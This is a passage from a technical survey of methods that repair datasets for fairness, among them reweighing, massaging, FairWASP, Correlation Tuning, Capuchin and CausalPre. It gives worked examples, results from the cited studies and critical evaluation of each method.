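Vᵢ = (P(i | group 0) − P(i | group 1)) / P(i)

V is positive for values that are more common in group 0 and negative for values that are more common in group 1. As in ordinary optimal transport, the unknowns are weights γᵢⱼ, which give the share of all people who move from value i to value j. After the move, the difference between the groups at value j is Σᵢ γᵢⱼVᵢ. The method minimises the cost of movement, with a small extra term that smooths the plan, subject to

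−Θⱼ ≤ Σᵢ γᵢⱼVᵢ ≤ Θⱼ for every value j

The user sets the tolerances Θⱼ and the overall distribution of the repaired data. The total variation distance between the groups is then at most half the sum of the tolerances. The constraints are linear, and Zhou and Mareček prove that a solution always exists, even with tolerances of zero. Their proof uses a map that replaces each value with a random draw from the chosen distribution.

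That map removes all information about the individual, but when the tolerance is zero there may be no better option. If a yes-or-no feature has different rates in the two groups, the only group-blind map that equalises the rates gives everyone the same chance of a "yes". In the running example, V changes steadily with the credit score, and full repair requires V to average zero at every repaired value. The map therefore has to mix high and low scorers throughout the scale, which destroys most of the ranking. LEACE has the same difficulty with a single column. Without group labels, a repair's only evidence of group membership is the person's score, so a non-zero tolerance matters much more here than in methods that use the labels.

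Zhou and Mareček tested the method on Adult by training random forests on unrepaired records and then repairing the test records. They adjusted only columns where the total variation distance between the groups exceeded 0.1. The map splits a person's record into several weighted records. They predicted a high income for that person if at least 5% of the weight fell on records the forest classified as high-income. They had no census figures, so they computed the group distributions from Adult's own labels.

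With race as the protected attribute and a tolerance of 0.001, the disparate impact ratio improved about as much as with LFR. It varied less between test runs, and accuracy fell only slightly. The improvement was smaller when sex was the protected attribute. The adjusted columns were age and working hours, but the forests relied more on education, which also differed between men and women. Dropping working hours and adjusting education in its place improved the average ratio but reduced accuracy. Tolerances of 0.01 and 0.001 gave similar results, while 0.0001 made them less stable.

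The experiment repaired only the inputs to an already trained model, so its results provide little evidence about training on repaired data. The 5% rule may also account for part of the improvement, since a low threshold for a positive prediction raises selection rates, which tends to bring the ratio closer to 1. The method handles only one protected attribute with two groups.

### Rank reordering

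Iman and Conover published a method in 1982 that changes the correlations between columns without changing the values in any column. It only changes who has which value. Applied to dataset repair, rank reordering works as follows:

1. Calculate a provisional score for each person with the desired correlations, for instance with the closed form.
2. Sort everyone by this provisional score, regardless of group.
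3. Sort the column's original values and hand them out in that order.

The table applies the closed form and then reordering to the six people from the earlier example of quantile repair, with τ = 0.1.

| Person | Original score | Closed form | After reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, lowest | 48 | 40.8 | 40 |
| First group, middle | 56 | 52.1 | 51 |
| First group, highest | 61 | 59.2 | 61 |
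| Second group, lowest | 40 | 42.2 | 44 |
| Second group, middle | 44 | 47.9 | 48 |
| Second group, highest | 51 | 57.8 | 56 |

The correlation with the group falls from 0.71 to 0.09, and the column still contains 40, 44, 48, 51, 56 and 61, so its mean, variance and bounds are unchanged. The values also remain whole numbers, so the repair adds no decimals that could reveal a person's group. However, the user can't set the correlation exactly, because a finite set of values can produce only certain correlations. The typical change is also slightly larger, at 4.9 points compared with 4.8 for the closed form. Relationships with columns left out of the provisional score can still shift.

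Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, tested whether data with more accurate correlations is also more useful. The September 2026 study used two language models to produce artificial survey respondents based on three real surveys of social attitudes, health, and income and work. When the models wrote ten respondents at a time instead of one, they exaggerated the correlations between answers. Robinson corrected the batches towards the correlations in respondents written one at a time, and one version of the correction used rank reordering to keep every column's values. The table compares the data with real survey answers before and after that version. Regression error is the average error in the coefficients of a regression chosen for each survey.

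| Survey and model | Correlation error, before | Correlation error, after | Regression error, before | Regression error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social attitudes, Qwen | 0.286 | 0.179 | 0.105 | 0.058 |
| Social attitudes, Llama | 0.417 | 0.186 | 0.101 | 0.093 |
| Health, Qwen | 0.396 | 0.247 | 0.157 | 0.145 |
| Health, Llama | 0.517 | 0.303 | 0.151 | 0.177 |
| Income and work, Qwen | 0.226 | 0.160 | 0.032 | 0.074 |
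| Income and work, Llama | 0.252 | 0.210 | 0.249 | 0.117 |

The correlations became more accurate in all six cases, but the regressions improved in four and got worse in two. In the worst case, the regression error more than doubled. Part of the improvement in correlations came from weakening them all. In a version of the correction without rank reordering, multiplying every correlation by a single number achieved at least 93% of the gain from adjusting each pair separately. For the health survey, even the reordered data had larger correlation errors than guessing zero for every pair would have given.

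The study is only indirect evidence about repaired data, because Robinson was trying to recover real correlations and a fairness repair deliberately removes one. But it shows that a regression can become less accurate even when a column keeps all its values and its correlations move closer to the truth. A user who knows which regression or other model they will fit can check for this by fitting it to the data before and after the repair and comparing the results.

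## Reweighting, adding and relabelling records

The repairs described so far change people's feature values. Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues warn in *FairWASP* (2024) that altering people's attributes or labels may be unethical or illegal in finance and healthcare. Other repairs leave the features alone and change how much each record counts, which records the dataset contains, or the label or group recorded for a person.

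Most of these methods target the link between A and the label Y, not the link between A and X. For example, if a firm hired 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women in its records, the phi coefficient between sex and hiring is 0.2.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method called reweighing. It gives every record with group a and label y the weight

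w(a, y) = P(a)P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of such records expected if group and label were independent, and the denominator is their actual share. Hired men make up 30% of the records but would make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% under independence, so each has a weight of 0.83. Rejected women have the same weight. Hired women and rejected men each make up 20% and have a weight of 1.25. All four combinations then have a weighted count of 50, and φ is zero.

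The weights preserve the size of each group and the overall hiring rate, because summing P(a)P(y) over the labels gives P(a) and summing it over the groups gives P(y). Moving each weight a fraction α of the way from 1 to its full value multiplies φ by 1 − α. Weights of about 0.92 and 1.13 would therefore leave φ at 0.1. The formula fails if no records have a particular combination of group and label, since there is nothing to weight.

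The training algorithm multiplies each record's error by its weight. According to *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), a binary label needs only four distinct weights with one binary protected attribute and eight with two. *FairReweighing* (2025) extends the method to numerical labels by estimating probability densities.

Reweighing does not fully remove the link between A and the features. Suppose hired people score ten points higher on a test than rejected people of the same sex, men score four points higher than women with the same label, and the overall gap between men and women is six points. Two of those six points come from men's higher hiring rate. Reweighing removes those two points and leaves the other four, so the test remains a proxy for sex.

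Reweighing can also harm the group with the higher rate of positive labels. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated an event, such as an illness, that a model had to predict. In one setting, the event affected 13.5% of a minority and 10% of everyone else. Reweighing narrowed the gap between the shares of cases missed in the two groups, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The share of the minority's cases that the model missed rose by six percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the harm.

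The labels in these simulations were correct. Ionescu and colleagues give postpartum depression as a case where labels might be wrong, because doctors screen women from ethnic minorities less often. If less screening makes the condition look rarer in a minority than it is, reweighing may partly correct the error.

### Resampling and relabelling

For training algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate and drop records until each combination of group and label has the size that reweighing would give it. In the hiring example, this means dropping ten hired men and ten rejected women, and duplicating ten rejected men and ten hired women. One version picks records at random. Another, preferential sampling, picks borderline cases, which it identifies by training a model to rank people by their probability of a favourable label.

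Their third method, which they call massaging, changes the labels. It relabels some women from rejected to hired and the same number of men from hired to rejected, which preserves the overall hiring rate. With n₁ men, n₀ women and a gap of d between their hiring rates, the number of pairs is

M = d · n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)

Relabelling one hired man as rejected and one rejected woman as hired lowers the men's hiring rate by 1/n₁ and raises the women's by 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of men and women. With 100 of each and a gap of 0.2, closing the gap takes M = 0.2 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 10 such pairs. The method chooses the lowest-ranked hired men and the highest-ranked rejected women because their labels are the least certain.

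Kamiran and Calders prove that no other method can equalise the rates with fewer label changes while preserving the overall rate. Therefore, if the recorded labels are correct, any classifier that selects half of these people, at the same rate for both sexes, must get at least 20 of the 200 wrong. In experiments with unmodified test data, massaging and preferential sampling reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy.

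### Solving for weights under constraints

Reweighing can also become an optimisation problem with a separate weight for every record, and this form can limit the link between A and a feature X. As before, let μ and σ be the original mean and standard deviation of X, and let p be the first group's share. The task is to choose weights wᵢ for the n records that

- minimise Σ (wᵢ − 1)²
- subject to wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = n
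- and Σ wᵢaᵢ = np, which keeps the group shares
- and Σ wᵢxᵢ = nμ and Σ wᵢxᵢ² = n(μ² + σ²), which keep the mean and variance of X
- and |Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)(aᵢ − p)| ≤ nτσ√(p(1 − p)), which limits the correlation to τ.

Every constraint is linear in the weights. The numerator and denominator of a correlation normally both depend on the weights, but fixing the means and variances makes the denominator constant. Fixing a variance is a non-convex constraint when the unknowns are feature values, but it is linear here because the values and their squares are known.

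The task is therefore a convex quadratic programme. Minimising the sum of |wᵢ − 1| instead makes it a linear programme. If no weights satisfy the constraints, the solver can prove that none exist by combining the constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1.

For the credit scores of the running example, with normal distributions in both groups and τ = 0.1, the solution is a simple formula. If a member of the first group scores z within-group standard deviations above the group's mean of 55, the weight is

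w = 1 − 0.462z + 0.267(z² − 1)

Scores of 45, 55 and 65 in this group have weights of 1.62, 0.73 and 0.56, and the second group's weights mirror these. Weighting the records this way gives group means of 51 and 49 and keeps the standard deviation at 10 without changing any score. But it reduces precision, so an average over the weighted data is about as precise as one over 74% as many equally weighted records.

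Reweighting cannot add values that are missing from the data. The six people in the earlier examples have scores of 48, 56 and 61 in one group and 40, 44 and 51 in the other. To keep the overall mean and variance and reach a correlation of 0.1, the group means could be no further apart than 50.7 and 49.3. With those means, the overall variance is greatest when all the weight in each group is on its lowest and highest scores, but it is still only 22.3, compared with the original 49.7. No weights can therefore satisfy the constraints. The closed-form repair could satisfy them because it gave these people new scores.

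More preservation constraints are easy to add. Preserving the means, variances and correlations of ten columns takes 65 linear constraints, far fewer than the number of records in most datasets. But each added constraint can make the weights more uneven and reduce precision further.

### FairWASP

The sum of squared changes treats all records as unrelated. Moving weight from one applicant to a near-identical one counts as much as moving it to someone completely different. FairWASP instead minimises the Wasserstein distance between the original and reweighted data. Let cᵢⱼ be the distance between records i and j, and let γᵢⱼ be the weight that moves from i to j. The method chooses γᵢⱼ ≥ 0 to

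- minimise Σ cᵢⱼγᵢⱼ
- subject to Σⱼ γᵢⱼ = 1 for every original record i
- and P(y)/(1 + ε) ≤ P′(y | a) ≤ (1 + ε)P(y) for every group a and label y.

The new weight of record j is the total weight it receives, Σᵢ γᵢⱼ. P(y) is the original share of label y, and P′(y | a) is its weighted share in group a. Multiplying the last line by the group's total weight makes it linear. The limits apply to both rejections and hires, so with ε = 0.1 the weighted hiring rates in the example must lie between 45.5% and 54.5%.

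Minimising the Wasserstein distance also helps later users of the data. If two datasets are close by this measure, any function that changes gradually from record to record has a similar average in both. Xiong and colleagues therefore expect models trained on the two to perform similarly.

A dataset of 12,800 records has about 164 million unknowns γᵢⱼ, so the algorithm solves an equivalent problem with far fewer:

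1. Set a price for violating each parity constraint. Two groups and two labels need only four prices.
2. For each original record, find the record with the lowest total of distance and price, and move the whole weight there. A record that attracts three others and keeps its own weight ends up with a weight of 4, and one that attracts nothing and loses its own has a weight of 0.
3. Use the resulting violations to rule out part of the range of possible prices, a technique called the cutting plane method.
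4. Repeat until the solution is within a set tolerance of the best possible one.

Because each record's weight moves as a whole, all the new weights are whole numbers. The repair therefore deletes some records and duplicates others, so it works with any training algorithm. Xiong and colleagues prove that whole-number weights are as good as fractional ones if step 2 has no ties at the optimal prices.

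This assumption can fail in small datasets. If two of five people have favourable labels and ε is zero, the weighted share of favourable labels in each group must be exactly two fifths. With whole-number weights that add up to five, this is possible only if one group is deleted entirely. In a large dataset, rounding affects only a few records.

In tests on synthetic data, FairWASP solved every problem within five seconds, while two leading commercial solvers exceeded the one-hour limit on datasets of more than 10,000 records. Xiong and colleagues then trained small neural networks on repaired versions of real datasets, including Adult, to compare FairWASP with reweighing, quantile repair, Optimized Pre-processing and learning fair representations. FairWASP consistently had one of the best trade-offs between AUC and the gap in average predictions between groups, including when the networks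 could not use A.

A second version, FairWASP-PW, compares the groups with each other and lets the overall rate of favourable labels change. To keep the ratio between two groups' rates within 1.25, it looks for a common rate that is within a factor of √1.25, or about 1.12, of both. This problem is not convex, but for a binary label the method only has to search over two numbers, a common rate for each label.

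### Choosing a subset

*Towards Fairness and Privacy* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) keeps or drops whole records and allows more than two protected groups. It uses a genetic algorithm to search for a subset with little discrimination. The algorithm starts with 100 candidate subsets and combines the least discriminatory ones, taking each keep-or-drop decision from either parent at random. It then flips 5% of the decisions and repeats for up to 500 rounds.

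The table shows the largest difference in favourable-label rates between any two groups. The random subset is the best of many, each keeping about half the records.

| Dataset and attribute | Original | Random subset | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Bank marketing, occupation | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Each search took less than five minutes on average. In another variant, Duong and Conrad kept all the original records and added selected synthetic ones. This worked less well on Adult and COMPAS, where gaps of 0.16 and 0.10 remained.

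The large improvement from random selection on COMPAS suggests that these scores partly reflect noisy rates in small groups. The objective also does nothing to keep the subset close to the original, so a subset of one hired man and one hired woman would score perfectly. Duong and Conrad acknowledge the concern that the method could remove minorities. They believe a suitable discrimination measure can prevent this, and suggest constraints on group sizes as future work.

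A genetic algorithm is also unnecessary for this measure, because the score depends only on how many records of each group and label remain. For the five racial groups in Adult, that means choosing ten numbers, which takes simple arithmetic. Genetic search makes more sense for measures that also depend on the features.

### Adding real records

In *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation*, Scarone, Viola and colleagues (2025) calculate how many records to add for each combination of group and label. They want to add real records from other sources because they consider it unacceptable to arbitrarily change a person's address, race or gender.

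The goal is for every group to have the same share of each label as the original dataset. This automatically preserves the overall shares. Let n_y be the number of records with label y and n_ay the number of those in group a. The method

1. finds the label for which n_ay/n_y is largest, which is the label most over-represented in group a, and calls this ratio r_a;
2. leaves the number of records with that label unchanged;
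3. adds records with each other label until there are r_a · n_y of them, rounded down.

In the hiring example, "hired" is over-represented among men, with a ratio of 60/100. The method therefore adds 20 rejected men to the existing 40, making 60, and adds 20 hired women. Both groups then have 120 members and a hiring rate of 50%.

The training part of the Adult dataset has 32,561 records, in which 10.9% of women and 30.6% of men have high incomes. By this formula, the repair requires adding 1,863 high-earning women and 5,875 low-earning men. Scarone and colleagues consider a bank that can find at most 3,000 such women and 4,500 such men, which is too few men for this repair. The bank can still equalise the rates by adding 2,077 of the women and all 4,500 of the men. The overall share of high earners then rises from 24.1% to 25.3%.

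Scarone and colleagues also repaired a version of COMPAS with 60,798 risk scores, each rated low, medium or high, for four combinations of race and sex. According to AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026), an exact solution would require more than 182,000 new records, but rounding reduces this to about 11,600 with a negligible effect on the remaining bias. The exact solution needs so many because the counts of the three ratings have no common factor, so each of the four groups would need as many records as the entire original dataset to match its shares of low, medium and high ratings exactly.

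The user can also allow some differences to remain. Scarone and colleagues needed only about 8,700 new records to equalise risk ratings across races while keeping the difference between men and women. Inserting and deleting records can also make a feature independent of A given a third variable.

Scarone and colleagues tested the method by treating part of each dataset as the external source. Models trained on repaired data did about as well as those trained on the original data for Adult and a credit default dataset, and better for COMPAS. However, they split each repaired dataset into training and test sets, so the models were not all tested on the same data. Some of the improvement may have come from the repaired data being easier to predict.

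Finding records to add may be the hardest part. A search for high-earning women could turn up people from a different region or year, whose other features follow different patterns. The repaired dataset is also no longer a representative sample, so nobody could use it to estimate the income gap between men and women.

### Correlation Tuning

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, argue that resampling, relabelling and synthetic data can disturb the correlations between all the features and the label. Their method, Correlation Tuning, changes only the recorded protected attribute. It randomly selects members of the advantaged group who have favourable labels and records them as members of the disadvantaged group.

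Let n_ay be the number of people in group a with label y, where 1 stands for the advantaged group and for the favourable label. Changing k people turns n₁₁ into n₁₁ − k and n₀₁ into n₀₁ + k. The phi coefficient is zero when its numerator is zero:

(n₁₁ − k)n₀₀ − n₁₀(n₀₁ + k) = 0

Solving for k gives

k = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / (n₁₀ + n₀₀)

In the hiring example, k = (60 × 60 − 40 × 40)/(40 + 60) = 20. The data now contain 80 men, 40 of them hired, and 120 women, 60 of them hired.

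The features can still act as proxies for sex. To offset this, a second version of the method searches for the best number of people to change, which may push φ below zero. It repeatedly trains a model and minimises the sum of its error rate, one minus its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall), and three measures of bias. These are the gaps between groups in selection rate and in true positive rate, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

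Xiao and colleagues tested both versions on ten tasks, one for each of two protected attributes in five datasets. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, credit card defaults and two medical surveys. They trained six types of model on each task and repeated every experiment 20 times. The table gives the average reduction in each measure of bias. MirrorFair, the strongest competitor, combines a model's predictions with those of a second model trained on data with the protected attribute flipped.

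| Method | Selection rates | True and false positive rates | True positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation Tuning, with search | 46.9% | 58.1% | 51.0% |
| Correlation Tuning, formula only | 57.4% | 54.6% | 40.6% |
| MirrorFair | 50.9% | 51.9% | 42.0% |
| LTDD | 29.2% | 9.8% | 3.1% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. For logistic regression on Adult, the version with search raised the share of high-earning women that the model identified from 18% to 36%, while accuracy fell from 82% to 81%. Repairing one attribute also had almost no effect on bias in the other, whereas Fair-SMOTE, a method that adds synthetic records, nearly doubled the other attribute's gap in selection rates.

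These results depend on letting the model use A. Correlation Tuning does not change the features or the labels, so a model trained without A would be the same as before. A model trained with A learns that women are more likely to have been hired than men with similar features, so it raises the scores of real women. Kamiran and Calders rule out models that use A to make predictions, because someone legally accountable for the decisions may not want to offset one form of discrimination with another.

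The more obvious objection is that the method falsifies the data. In the repaired example, a third of the people recorded as hired women are men, and women appear to make up 60% of applicants when the true share is 50%. The next table shows how the other methods reach equal rates with the same 200 people.

| Method | Men hired | Women hired | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | How much each record counts |
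| Massaging | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | The labels of 20 people |
| Adding records | 60 of 120 | 60 of 120 | 40 new people |
| Correlation Tuning | 40 of 80 | 60 of 120 | The recorded sex of 20 men |

Xiao and colleagues respond that the data still closely reflects the real world because everything except A stays the same, but they advise using it only for training. That restriction is essential because anyone who audited the repaired data would find equal hiring rates, even though the firm hired 60% of men and 40% of women when people are grouped by their true sex. A later repair that used the altered column would also subtract the wrong group differences. The method is therefore unsuitable for data that an organisation publishes or shares.

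A developer who may legally use A could still apply reweighing in-house, since the formula takes almost no extra computing time. But Xiao and colleagues compared their method with five others, and reweighing was not among them. Reweighing also reduces φ to zero and keeps the records truthful, so their experiments do not show that falsifying people's group membership has any advantage over it.

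## Deciding which correlations to remove and which to keep

The repairs described so far weaken every link with A, but some links may be legitimate. A fire service that tests whether applicants can carry a heavy load up a ladder will probably hire more men than women, even if the examiners are impartial. A US employer can defend such a test as a business necessity. Removing the link between sex and strength from the service's records would make it harder to tell who can do the job. A selective repair keeps the links that run through such qualifications and removes the rest.

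### Admissible features and conditional independence

A feature is admissible if the protected attribute may legitimately influence decisions through it. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the university admitted 44.3% of men but 34.6% of women. Women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people, and within departments the figures slightly favoured women. Whether this clears the university of discrimination depends on whether choice of department is admissible.

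A small table shows how an overall gap can disappear within departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| English | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

The disparate impact ratio is 0.54, yet sex makes no difference within either department. Admission and sex are conditionally independent given the department, which means that they carry no information about each other once the department is known. Writing L for the admissible features, the condition is

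P(y | a, l) = P(y | l) for every group a and every value l

Demographic parity is the special case in which no feature is admissible. Enforcing it here would create gaps within departments. Reweighing gives men and women the same overall admission rate of 40%, but the weighted rates become 48% for men and 72% for women in physics, and 13% for men and 30% for women in English.

Equal overall rates can also hide discrimination. Salimi and colleagues describe a college where one department admits 80% of men and 20% of women, and the other does the reverse. Most people apply to the department that disfavours their sex, so the college admits 32% of men and 32% of women.

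Comparing men and women within departments can also mislead. In another of their examples, a college admits every qualified applicant and nobody else, and half of each sex is qualified. One department admits 100% of men, because the few who apply there are all qualified, and 80% of women. The other admits 44% of men and 20% of women. These rates make the college look biased against women in both departments.

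### Inserting and deleting records

To tell such cases apart, Salimi and colleagues define fairness by what would happen under an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. A decision O is justifiably fair if

P(o | do(A = 0), do(K = k)) = P(o | do(A = 1), do(K = k))

for every set of features K that includes all the admissible ones. The notation do(A = 0) means that an intervention sets A to 0. In other words, changing the protected attribute must not change the chance of any decision while the admissible features are held fixed.

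A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, makes this easier to check. A decision is justifiably fair if every chain of arrows from A to the decision passes through an admissible feature. Since users rarely know the full graph, Salimi and colleagues prove a sufficient condition that can be checked from the training data alone. If Y is independent of A and the inadmissible features N together, given L, then any classifier trained on the data is justifiably fair, provided its predictions closely match the label's probabilities in that data.

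This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fair data can violate it. If users list only the department as admissible in the last college's data, qualifications count as inadmissible, and a repair would remove the link between qualifications and admission. Users therefore have to list every legitimate feature, not just the one that explains the gap.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to train only on admissible features. This can reduce accuracy, and it does not help an organisation that has to release every column. Capuchin, the system that Salimi and colleagues built, instead inserts and deletes records. It borrows a rule from database theory called a multivalued dependency: among records with the same admissible values, every combination of A and N that occurs must occur with every label that occurs. The repair then works as follows:

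1. Number identical records 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that each is distinct.
2. List the candidate records, which are the original ones and those needed to complete the combinations.
3. Give each candidate a yes-or-no variable for whether it belongs in the repaired data.
4. Add "hard" clauses that enforce the rule, and "soft" clauses that ask to keep each original record and leave out each new one.
5. Use a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies all the hard clauses and as many soft ones as possible. Each broken soft clause is one inserted or deleted record.

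The smallest repair is not always a sensible one. Suppose a department rejects three men, admits two men and rejects two women. Removing a rejected man and a rejected woman and adding an admitted woman leaves two men and one woman admitted, and two men and one woman rejected. This repair takes three changes and corresponds to an example in the paper. Deleting the two admitted men takes only two changes, but the department then admits nobody.

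The numbering also makes the rule stricter than independence. A department that rejects three people of each sex and admits two already treats the sexes equally, but its data break the rule because the third rejected man has no admitted counterpart. The reduction therefore does not always find the smallest repair, although Salimi and colleagues state as a theorem that it does.

They also offer two methods that work with tables of counts. For each value of L, one table shows how often each combination of A and N occurs with each label. Independence holds when every row of the table is a multiple of the same row. Matrix factorisation looks for a nearby table with this property. Independent coupling calculates one directly from the row and column totals:

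P′(a, n, l, y) = P(a, n, l) · P(y | l)

This keeps the joint distribution of all the features and changes only how they relate to the label.

According to Salimi and colleagues, finding the smallest repair is NP-hard even for a single independence condition, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. But each value of L is a separate problem, so many computers can share the work. Repairing the Adult dataset took 12 seconds with independent coupling, 20 with matrix factorisation and 30 to 40 with MaxSAT.

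In the Adult experiment, Salimi and colleagues treated sex as the protected attribute. They classed marital status as inadmissible because the income column reports household income for married people, and more of the married people in the data are men. The admissible features included age, education, occupation and working hours. They measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a favourable prediction for men and women with the same admissible features.

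A partial MaxSAT repair removed almost half of this discrimination and reduced accuracy by only one percentage point. The repairs were about as fair as dropping sex and marital status, and much more accurate. Salimi and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the repairs enforcing independence only approximately, so some of the accuracy comes from information that a full repair would have removed. The remaining bias was mostly not statistically significant and generally favoured women.

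They also compared Capuchin with quantile repair and Optimized Pre-Processing on a simplified version of COMPAS. Both methods brought overall rates closer together but increased the racial differences among people with similar convictions and charges, as reweighing does in the admissions table. Some of these increases were not statistically significant. Both methods were also at a disadvantage because they were designed to transform test data as well as training data, and only the training data was repaired.

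### Moving or redrawing values

Capuchin counts inserted and deleted records but not how much the inserted ones differ from the originals. *OTClean* (2024) uses optimal transport to account for these differences. It looks for the transport plan that changes the data least while making the repaired distribution satisfy the conditional independence. In ordinary optimal transport the target distribution is given, but OTClean has to find it. Independence requires certain products of unknown probabilities to be equal, so the problem is no longer a linear programme. OTClean relaxes the problem and adds an entropy term, which favours spread-out plans and makes the optimisation smoother and faster.

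The best evidence on OTClean's performance comes from a competing paper, *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025), which found that OTClean worked reasonably well on COMPAS but ran out of memory on Adult, on a machine with 256 GB. The paper's own method, also called CausalPre, requires no causal graph, but users still have to label features as admissible or inadmissible. It relies on a sufficient condition for a classifier to be justifiably fair, which is that every causal arrow into the label starts at a permitted feature, meaning one that is admissible or has no bearing on fairness. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) uses the same condition. CausalPre aims to keep the original distribution of all the features and redraw the label according to the permitted features alone.

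With many columns, there are too many combinations of values to estimate this distribution directly. CausalPre therefore

1. measures the mutual information between every pair of columns;
2. sorts the columns into small, overlapping groups whose members are strongly related;
3. adds a group that contains the label and the permitted features most strongly related to it;
4. fills a new dataset one group at a time, drawing each value according to the columns already filled.

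The result is a synthetic dataset whose rows no longer describe particular people. It suits model training but not a register of individuals.

Zheng and colleagues trained three types of classifier on repaired data and tested them on unmodified data. They considered a repair valid if it produced less discrimination than the original data and a higher AUC than dropping the protected and inadmissible columns. Only CausalPre was consistently valid. On the Adult dataset, its AUC was on average 1.67% higher than that of Capuchin's matrix factorisation, with similar or better fairness. On a census dataset of 196,130 records and 28 columns, CausalPre took less than two minutes and reduced AUC by less than 0.7%. Discrimination fell by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for random forests and 59% for neural networks. On synthetic data with 60 million records, CausalPre handled 70 columns, while matrix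 factorisation ran out of memory at 20.

Redrawing the label from the permitted features can turn direct discrimination into indirect discrimination, a drawback these scores do not capture. Suppose an employer of manual workers hires 60% of men and 20% of women and ignores strength. Of 100 men and 100 women, 80 men and 20 women are strong. The employer hires 52% of strong people and 28% of the others, only because most of the strong people are men. If a repair redraws the hiring decisions at these rates, 47% of men and 33% of women are hired. The repaired data satisfy conditional independence given strength, but someone using them could wrongly conclude that the employer valued strength.

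Independent coupling gives the same result, since it also uses P(y | l). Another method calculates the hiring rate for each sex at each level of strength and averages the two rates with equal weight. Everyone then has a 40% chance of being hired, which also satisfies conditional independence but leaves no gap. Conditional independence alone therefore doesn't determine how much of the gap should remain.

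### Building the independence into private data

An organisation that publishes synthetic data may also need differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. The usual method adds random noise to the statistics used to generate the data. Repairing the data before adding the noise can waste part of the privacy budget, the limit on how much the output may reveal about individuals, while repairing it afterwards adds to the distortion caused by the noise.

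*Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis* (Ghahramanpour and Milani, 2026) avoids both problems with a method called PrivCI. It builds on an existing method that connects the columns in a tree by choosing the strongest links that don't create a loop. PrivCI also rejects any link that would create a path from A to Y without an admissible feature in between. In Adult, for example, the tree can link marital status directly to sex or to income, but not to both. PrivCI then measures the chosen pairs of columns with added noise, fits a model to these measurements and draws synthetic records from the model.

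Ghahramanpour and Milani compared PrivCI with PreFair, an earlier method with a similar aim, on five datasets. For logistic regressions trained on the synthetic data, the average change in AUC relative to PreFair was as follows:

| Dataset | Change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Adult | 0.00 |
| COMPAS | +0.09 |
| Dutch census | +0.04 |
| German credit | +0.05 |
| Law school | +0.10 |

The two methods did not differ significantly in how much conditional dependence they left between A and Y. PrivCI significantly reduced differences in error rates between groups only on the Dutch and law school data. A tree also captures few relationships directly. With 12 columns, it links only 11 of the 66 pairs, so the synthetic data may weaken many correlations that have nothing to do with A.

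### Repair size as a measure of unfairness

The amount of repair a dataset needs can measure its unfairness. *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (Vologdin, Tao and Gilad, 2026) defines one such measure as the smallest number of records that must be inserted or deleted for a chosen independence condition to hold. This measure doesn't require a trained model.

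They estimate this number with a MaxSAT method based on Capuchin's and add noise for privacy. In the Adult dataset, making income independent of sex took an estimated 4,574 changes, compared with 1,228 for race. The estimate for sex is plausible, since adding about 4,500 high-earning women would equalise men's and women's rates of high income. Results from trained models were much less consistent. Across seven privately trained models with accuracies between 78% and 84%, the gap between men's and women's predicted rates of high income ranged from 0.03 to 0.23.

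The solver is too slow for a large dataset, so Vologdin and colleagues split the data into chunks of 100 records and add up the results. Chance differences within a chunk can therefore count as unfairness. The measure also grows with the size of the dataset, so comparing datasets requires dividing by the number of records. The number of changes can be small even when a small group is treated very unfairly, because equalising the outcomes of 20 people never requires changing many records.

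### When balancing creates new dependence

Reweighing and resampling balance a dataset by making Y independent of A, without using any admissible features. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model trained on the balanced data no longer relies on the unwanted link.

They added artificial marks to images and text to serve as A. In one task, a model judged whether a handwritten digit was small or large, and the colour of a noisy strip at the top of the image was linked to the answer. In another, the model predicted from the text of an Amazon review whether readers had found it helpful, and the marks were altered spellings of common words. The table shows accuracy on test data without the link, both overall and in the group with the lowest accuracy.

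| Task | Training data | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Not balanced | 72% | 38% |
| Digits | Balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Reviews | Equal numbers of each label | 56% | 9% |
| Reviews | Balanced | 58% | 40% |
| Digits with a second linked mark | Balanced | 65% | 56% |
| Digits, colour set by A and Y together | Balanced | 67% | 0% |

Balancing worked well for the simple digits. For the reviews, it made the model fairer, but Schrouff and colleagues concluded that the model was not the best possible one. Balancing failed when a second, unbalanced mark was also linked to the label, and when a single feature mixed information about A and Y.

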